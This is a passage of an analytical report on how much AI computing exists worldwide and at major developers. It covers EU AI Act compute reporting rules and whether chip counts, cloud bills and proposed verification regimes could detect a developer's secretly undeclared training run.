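The United States restricts exports of leading AI chips to China, but some are smuggled in. According to Epoch AI, a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that over 100,000 chips were smuggled there in 2024, though the estimate is very uncertain.

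Epoch AI later put the smuggled amount at 300,000 to 1.6 million H100e for 2024 and 2025 together. This range is not directly comparable with the earlier figure, because it covers two years and each newer chip counts as more H100e. Epoch's median estimate of official Nvidia chip sales to China since 2022 is 400,000 H100e, so smugglers may have supplied more than official sales did.

This range for smuggled chips is plausible, but most of its upper half depends on undocumented cases. Press reports described about $1 billion in black-market chips in one quarter of 2025, and a US indictment alleged sales of up to $2.5 billion in servers. If the combined $3.5 billion had all bought Blackwell chips at about $40,000 each, it would come to about 220,000 H100e. Tens of thousands of chips are also allegedly missing from a Singaporean cloud provider.

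This uncertainty does not affect the world total. Nvidia's revenue already includes the smuggled chips, so adding them again would count them twice. The chips are in the total but under the wrong owner, like the bigeye tuna whose papers named the wrong ocean.

Official Nvidia sales to China since 2022 and Chinese-made chips from 2024 and 2025 total about 1.1 million H100 equivalents. Smuggled chips would raise this to between 1.4 million and 2.7 million. None of these figures include chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

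### How closely the two routes agree

The table changes one input at a time in the sales estimate for 2025. The utilisation values are illustrative.

| Change | Operations in 2025 (10^29, 16-bit) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.1 |
| Chips take two quarters to enter service instead of one | 0.8 |
| Utilisation is 25% | 0.8 |
| Utilisation is 45% | 1.4 |
| Makers outside the count supply a tenth of the world's stock | 1.2 |
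| Two-quarter lag and 25% utilisation | 0.6 |
| Makers outside the count and 45% utilisation | 1.5 |

A fair range is therefore about 0.6 to 1.5 × 10^29. Most of the width comes from uncertainty about utilisation, which no company discloses in its accounts, so better sales data would hardly narrow it.

Analysts can't yet use cloud revenue to get an independent total for the whole industry. Google's cloud figures, for example, combine chip rental with paid access to its Gemini models. Analysts can instead use the chip count to estimate rental income. If cloud companies had rented out half of the 9.7 million H100e for 80% of the hours, at $1.40 to $1.95 an hour, they would have earned about $48 billion to $66 billion in 2025. A published total far outside that range would suggest that the count, the prices or the rented share was wrong.

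For single companies, predicted revenue sometimes matches reported revenue well. Epoch AI estimated CoreWeave's stock of chips from the numbers and power capacity the company had disclosed. It then assumed the chips were rented 80% of the time, at $2 an hour for H100s and $3 for Blackwell. This gave a predicted 2025 revenue of $4.93 billion, and CoreWeave reported $5.1 billion. The match is encouraging but doesn't prove much, because the prices are round guesses and a lower price with a higher rented share would fit equally well.

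OpenAI has published the electrical power of its data centres, which can be compared with its cloud bills. Epoch AI converted the power into a number of chips using the typical electricity use of Nvidia servers.

| OpenAI's chips (H100e) | From cloud spending | From power |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 506,000 (297,000 to 773,000) | 384,000 (276,000 to 485,000) |
| End of 2025 | 1.64 million (1.14 to 2.41 million) | 1.74 million (1.25 to 2.19 million) |

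(The ranges are 90% intervals.)

The two methods' estimates differ by about 6% for 2025 and about a third for 2024. The spending estimate is less certain, with a 2025 range from about 30% below its central value to almost 50% above it. Yearly bills also don't show how much capacity a fast-growing company had at year-end. The power figure is OpenAI's own, so agreement with it is not a fully independent check.

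The spending and power estimates agree less closely for Anthropic. A leaked OpenAI memo put Anthropic's power at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of OpenAI's, but Anthropic's cloud bill for the year was 42% of OpenAI's. Scaling down OpenAI's spending-based compute estimate by that ratio gives about 690,000 H100e for Anthropic, while the power figure gives 1.19 million.

OpenAI, a competitor, may have misjudged Anthropic's power, but satellite images suggest that one Amazon campus in Indiana held about 470,000 H100e for Anthropic. Another in Mississippi probably held about 200,000, and Anthropic also rented many chips from Google, so the low figure is probably wrong. Anthropic may have paid less per H100e because Amazon's and Google's own chips are cheaper than Nvidia's, or it may have added most of its capacity late in the year. Either would make an estimate from its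 yearly bill too low.

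## Comparing the count with what AI developers report

An analyst who has counted chips also needs to know how much computing AI developers reported, which is harder to find out than a country's reported fish catch. Governments publish their fleets' catches every year, but AI developers report only some of their training runs, often in confidence, and no law described below requires them to report the rest of their computing.

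### What developers have to report

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rule. A developer must notify the European Commission of any general-purpose model, such as a large language model, that it trains with more than 10^25 operations and puts on the EU market. The law presumes such a model is among the most capable. The developer must also assess the model's risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against attack.

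The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain what to put in the notice. They are not binding, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them. The developer should estimate the compute before the main training run starts, and has two weeks to notify the Commission once it knows the model will pass the threshold. The developer gives the figure to two significant digits, for example 2.3 × 10^25, and describes how it calculated the figure.

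The estimate may be off by up to 30%, so a report of 2.3 × 10^25 is acceptable if the true figure is between about 1.6 and 3.0 × 10^25. A developer that honestly estimates 9 × 10^24 sends no notice, although the true figure could be as high as 1.17 × 10^25.

The developer can choose between two methods. One multiplies the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and their utilisation, like the estimate for the whole industry. The other works from the model's design, and for many language models it is:

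Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers training adjusts, and tokens are the word fragments the model reads. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12, or about 7.5 × 10^22 operations.

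The guidelines leave a good deal out of the figure:

| Computing | Does the developer have to count it? |
|---|---|
| The main training run and later fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic training data, including samples it throws away | Yes |
| Training other models whose weights it merges into this one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that it makes public | No |
| Testing the model | No |
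| Exploratory research, and failed experiments with synthetic data | No |
| Training a "parent" model whose outputs teach this one (distillation) | No |
| Training helper models, such as one that scores answers | No |

Developers' compute reports also count every operation equally, whatever its precision, so an analyst has to know whether the developer used 8-bit or 16-bit numbers before comparing a report with a chip count.

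Excluding parent models could hide a lot of computing. A developer could train a very large model, keep it in-house and use it to teach a smaller one, and the smaller model's figure would omit the computing used to train the parent. But Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies that the Act may also cover models they never release. If so, the parent would need its own notice.

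The European Commission could not punish a missing notice until 2 August 2026. Since then, according to its AI Act help desk, it has been able to demand information, ask for access to a model and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. It sent its first formal requests later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* lists their subjects as safety, security, outside evaluations, monitoring, copyright and training data, so checking compute does not seem to have been a priority.

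The number of notices should grow. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 within months and that the Commission had not committed to raising the threshold. But the notices go to the Commission, so outsiders cannot subtract them from their own count.

American rules give outsiders even less information. A 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, uses the same threshold to decide which developers it covers. They must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, but they don't have to disclose how much compute they used. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

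### Models with no published figure

Some developers, mostly those that let anyone download their models, publish the numbers voluntarily. The Commission took one of its worked examples from a public model card (a short document describing a model), which gave 370,000 hours on H100 chips. The Commission assumed 50% utilisation and calculated about 6.5 × 10^23 operations.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google usually publish no such figure for their leading models. Epoch AI says that its data on closed frontier models, the most advanced ones that developers keep on their own servers, have been limited since early 2025. Legal duties to publish do not guarantee complete records either. The Act requires a public summary of each model's training data, and AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found one for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. (OpenAI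 may not need a second one if it built Sol from Luna.)

Without chip-hours or a token count, outsiders usually estimate compute from spending. Suppose the press reports that a training run cost $500 million. At $2 per chip-hour, that pays for 250 million chip-hours, or about 2.2 × 10^26 operations on H100s at 25% utilisation. But the price could plausibly be anywhere from $1.50 to $3 and the utilisation from 15% to 35%, the ranges that Denain and Wu (2026) used for the main part of training in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. With those ranges, the same $500 million could mean anywhere from 0.9 to 4.2 × 10^26 operations.

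Sometimes there is not even a price to start from. Epoch AI estimated GPT-5's training compute from what new techniques made possible. OpenAI had spent roughly $200 million on the first stage of training GPT-4.5 and $2 million on the later stage. With the new techniques, it could match GPT-4.5 by spending only $20 million on the first stage and the same $2 million on the later one. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 probably took less compute than GPT-4.5. The argument is sensible, but it only shows what OpenAI could have done, and the actual figure could differ a lot.

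These estimates cannot replace the missing reports. Subtracting an outsider's estimate of the training runs from an outsider's estimate of the chips only compares two sets of assumptions, and neither estimate would change if a developer hid something.

### One hidden run in the industry total

Suppose a developer secretly trains a model on 100,000 chips, each about as fast as an H100, for 90 days:

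- 90 days = 7.8 million seconds
- 100,000 × 10^15 × 7.8 million = 7.8 × 10^26 operations at peak speed
- 7.8 × 10^26 × 35% = about 2.7 × 10^26 operations

This is 27 times the EU's threshold and, by the sales estimate, about 0.25% of the 1.1 × 10^29 operations that the world's AI chips performed in 2025. The table shows how many such runs would fit within that estimate's errors.

| Source of error in the 2025 total | Size (operations) | Equivalent number of hidden runs |
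|---|---|---|
| The whole plausible range, 0.6 to 1.5 × 10^29 | 9 × 10^28 | about 330 |
| Chips enter service after two quarters instead of one | 3 × 10^28 | about 110 |
| Utilisation is 36% instead of 35% | 3 × 10^27 | about 12 |

One percentage point of utilisation is twelve times as much compute as the hidden run uses. An error in the chip count alone can also hide the run, since the revenue method's count was about 900,000 H100e below Nvidia's own shipment figures, nine times as many chips as the run needs.

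### One hidden run at a single developer

The comparison is more likely to work for a single company, because its data centres, power supply and cloud contracts may be known. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a central estimate and a 90% interval for five developers at the end of 2025.

If a developer accurately declares everything its chips were doing except the hidden run, the analyst can subtract the declared chips from the estimate to get a gap. The analyst can be fairly sure the gap is real if it remains even when the true number of chips is at the bottom of the interval. For that to happen, the hidden run must use more chips than the difference between the central estimate and the bottom of the interval.

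| Developer | Central estimate (H100e) | Bottom of interval (H100e) | Smallest hidden run that stands out (H100e) | The same over 90 days (10^26 operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 | 492,000 | 13 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 | 575,000 | 16 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 | 348,000 | 9.5 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 | 390,000 | 11 |
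| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000 | 64,000 | 1.7 |

(The last two columns are arithmetic from the published intervals, at 35% utilisation.)

A secret run on 100,000 chips would stand out only at SpaceXAI, which kept most of its chips in the two well-documented Colossus data centres. Now that SpaceX rents out some of its capacity, accounting for its chips would also require its customers' records.

At OpenAI, the run would use about 6% of the chips while it lasted. If OpenAI's chip stock grew at a constant rate during 2025, its chips performed about 10^28 operations over the year, and the run would be less than 3% of that total. Because the estimate relies on OpenAI's own power figures, a company that wanted to hide a run in a separate data centre could leave that building out of its reported power, which would also lower the estimate.

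Hidden training runs do not become easier to detect as they grow. Epoch AI finds that the largest training runs have grown four- to fivefold a year, roughly as fast as OpenAI's stock of chips. A leading developer's biggest run therefore stays about the same share of its total computing.

### Where the rest of the compute goes

The test above assumed that the developer accounts for everything else its chips do. No developer does, and most of that computing is lawful and doesn't have to be reported. Denain and Wu estimated how much of three companies' research and development (R&D) spending on compute went to final training runs, the runs that produced released models.

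| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. The spending figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, come from documents they filed before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange, so they are better evidence than OpenAI's figure, which comes from press reports. The cost of the final runs is an outside estimate for all three companies. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train.

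Shares of spending also differ from shares of operations. Experiments use chips less efficiently than large training runs because researchers wait between runs, fix bugs and restart failed jobs. If OpenAI's final runs reached 35% utilisation and its other research only 15%, final runs would account for 9.6% of its research spending but about 20% of its research operations, which is still a minority.

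Serving users takes another large part of developers' compute. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, according to Epoch AI. For Anthropic, Epoch AI uses press reports of $4.1 billion for training, which it takes to mean all R&D compute, and $2.7 billion for serving users.

If OpenAI's final runs in 2025 took a tenth of the research half, a rough estimate is that they used 5 × 10^26 of the year's 10^28 operations. Reports that covered every final run would then leave a gap of 95%, even if OpenAI had hidden nothing. The gap would still be 95% if OpenAI had also trained a secret model on chips that would otherwise have run experiments.

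This is the main reason a gap is weaker evidence here than it is for fish. Auction statistics still count southern bluefin that a crew leaves out of its logbook, and they list it as southern bluefin. Chip sales and cloud bills don't show what the chips computed. The closest case in the tuna trade is a crew logging southern bluefin as bigeye, which hides the illegal fish in a much larger legal catch. A secret run on 100,000 chips would cost about $420 million at $1.95 per chip-hour, or about a tenth of what Anthropic spent on research computing in 2025.

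The boundary between research and training also depends partly on intent. The Commission lets developers leave out computing that improves a model only through what people learn from it. A developer could start a very large run as an experiment and decide later whether to release the result, so two honest companies might classify similar runs differently.

An analyst also cannot test the method on years when developers had no reason to cheat, because the EU began requiring developers to report only in August 2025 and the reported figures are not public.

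### Records of what the chips did

Researchers who study how to verify AI rules have mostly concluded that somebody has to record what happens inside the data centre. Shavit (2023) proposed an early system for doing this in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, named after a language model. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model it is working on. The developer keeps enough information about each training run to prove to inspectors how that model was trained. Monitors track the chip supply so that nobody can collect a large number of chips unnoticed.

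Inspectors would need to check only a small sample of chips. If 100,000 of OpenAI's 1.74 million chips had worked on the hidden run, a random sample of about 50 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. For the 16 million H100e in service worldwide, the sample would be about 480, if all the chips were H100s. By contrast, the sales estimate can be off by the equivalent of hundreds of such runs. Sampling works only if the inspectors have a complete list of chips and nobody can tamper with the snapshots.

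*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates two problems. Inspectors have to check that declared uses are what the developer claims, and that there are no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) contains the nearest proposal to a catch reconciliation for hidden data centres. Chip makers would report their output, specifications and sales to an international registry, and inspectors would compare the entries with factory logs, customs and shipping papers, and cloud companies' purchases. This would help most with smuggled chips, which are listed under the wrong owner in sales data. Smugglers may have moved 300,000 to 1.6 million H100e to China in 2024 and 2025, enough for 3 to 16 clusters of 100,000 if buyers could gather them in one place.

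A chip registry can't show what anyone did with the chips, so other proposals add a registry of use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes two kinds. In the simple kind, the data centre's operator records each job's size, project and type (training or serving users). Someone could hide a large training run by splitting it into jobs that look unrelated. Because nobody reruns the jobs, this registry, like a skipper's logbook, gives no strong guarantee. The detailed kind keeps a transcript of each training run, with the data, the settings and saved copies of the model, so that an inspector can repeat part of the run and compare results.

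Cloud companies' records could provide a partial check without new technology. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so both the developer and the cloud company record each rented chip-hour, just as two customs offices record a shipment of tuna. A developer can't easily hide these hours, although the cloud company may not know what they were used for. Google and Meta own most of their chips, so much of their use isn't recorded by a second company. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats rules that make cloud companies identify their customers as a step toward a registry, but doubts that they would work between rival states, where the cloud operator might be helping with the deception.

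Baker and colleagues also propose comparing declared work with measured computing inside the building. Power meters and other sensors would estimate how much computing the chips did in total. Trusted chips would rerun parts of the declared work to confirm it, and inspectors would check that the declared jobs add up to the measured total. This would replace the outsider's guess at how busy the chips were with a measurement.

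Inspectors would still have difficulty judging efficiency, because they must know how fast an honest job would run. Suppose a developer declares a 90-day run on 100,000 chips at 25% utilisation, when the same work could have run at 35%. The work would then need only 71% of the chip time, and the other 29% would be enough for a secret run of about 8 × 10^25 operations, eight times the EU's threshold. Baker and colleagues list predicting a job's best possible efficiency among the problems researchers still have to solve.

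The strictest proposal avoids part of this problem by reversing the burden of proof. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty under which countries would accept continuous on-site checks of all chip use at declared clusters. If the treaty's technical body could not be confident that the chips were doing nothing forbidden, the owner would have to switch them off. The treaty might also restrict the precision of the chips' calculations, to distinguish AI work from other computing. Proving that chips are off is fairly easy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests stacking them on a table, without the cooling and network connections they need.

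These sources take their precedents mostly from arms control. Shavit refers to nuclear inspections, the START treaties on nuclear weapons and financial audits, and the draft treaty cites the round-the-clock surveillance that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses alongside its inspectors. The comparison with unreported fish catches is this report's own.

### Secrecy and cost

The most serious objection to these proposals is that they would expose trade secrets. A transcript detailed enough to prove how a developer trained a model would also let a competitor copy the model. Baker and colleagues add that verification could slow innovation and concentrate information and power in the hands of whoever runs it.

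Shavit responds by proposing a system that lets inspectors confirm compliance without learning the developer's models, data or training settings. Baker and colleagues suggest doing the analysis in small computing centres that both sides physically secure, and letting only the verdict out. They would check only projects that use thousands of chips for months, and would require several parties to agree before anyone used the monitoring equipment to enforce a rule.

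These replies are reasonable as designs, but much of the equipment does not exist yet. Baker and colleagues acknowledge this and expect that monitoring built into or attached to chips will remain possible to circumvent until research makes substantial progress. Their paper is a working draft that has not been formally peer reviewed. A company that refused to hand over its transcripts today because nobody could yet protect them would have a reasonable objection.

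Cost is a weaker objection, at least for the largest developers. Baker and colleagues expect that some insecure chips would need replacing if monitoring had to be inside the chip. Network taps and power sensors could be added to existing machines, although somebody would still have to make and install them and build the trusted centres.

Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need no new hardware and have many precedents. Nobody knows how often they would work, because that depends on how many people took part in the secret run and how loyal they were. But a run on 100,000 chips for three months is hard to organise without many people knowing about it. The Commission can already ask developers for documents, so its staff could start by checking whether the hours on a developer's cloud invoices match the training runs the developer has notified and the other uses it is willing to describe.
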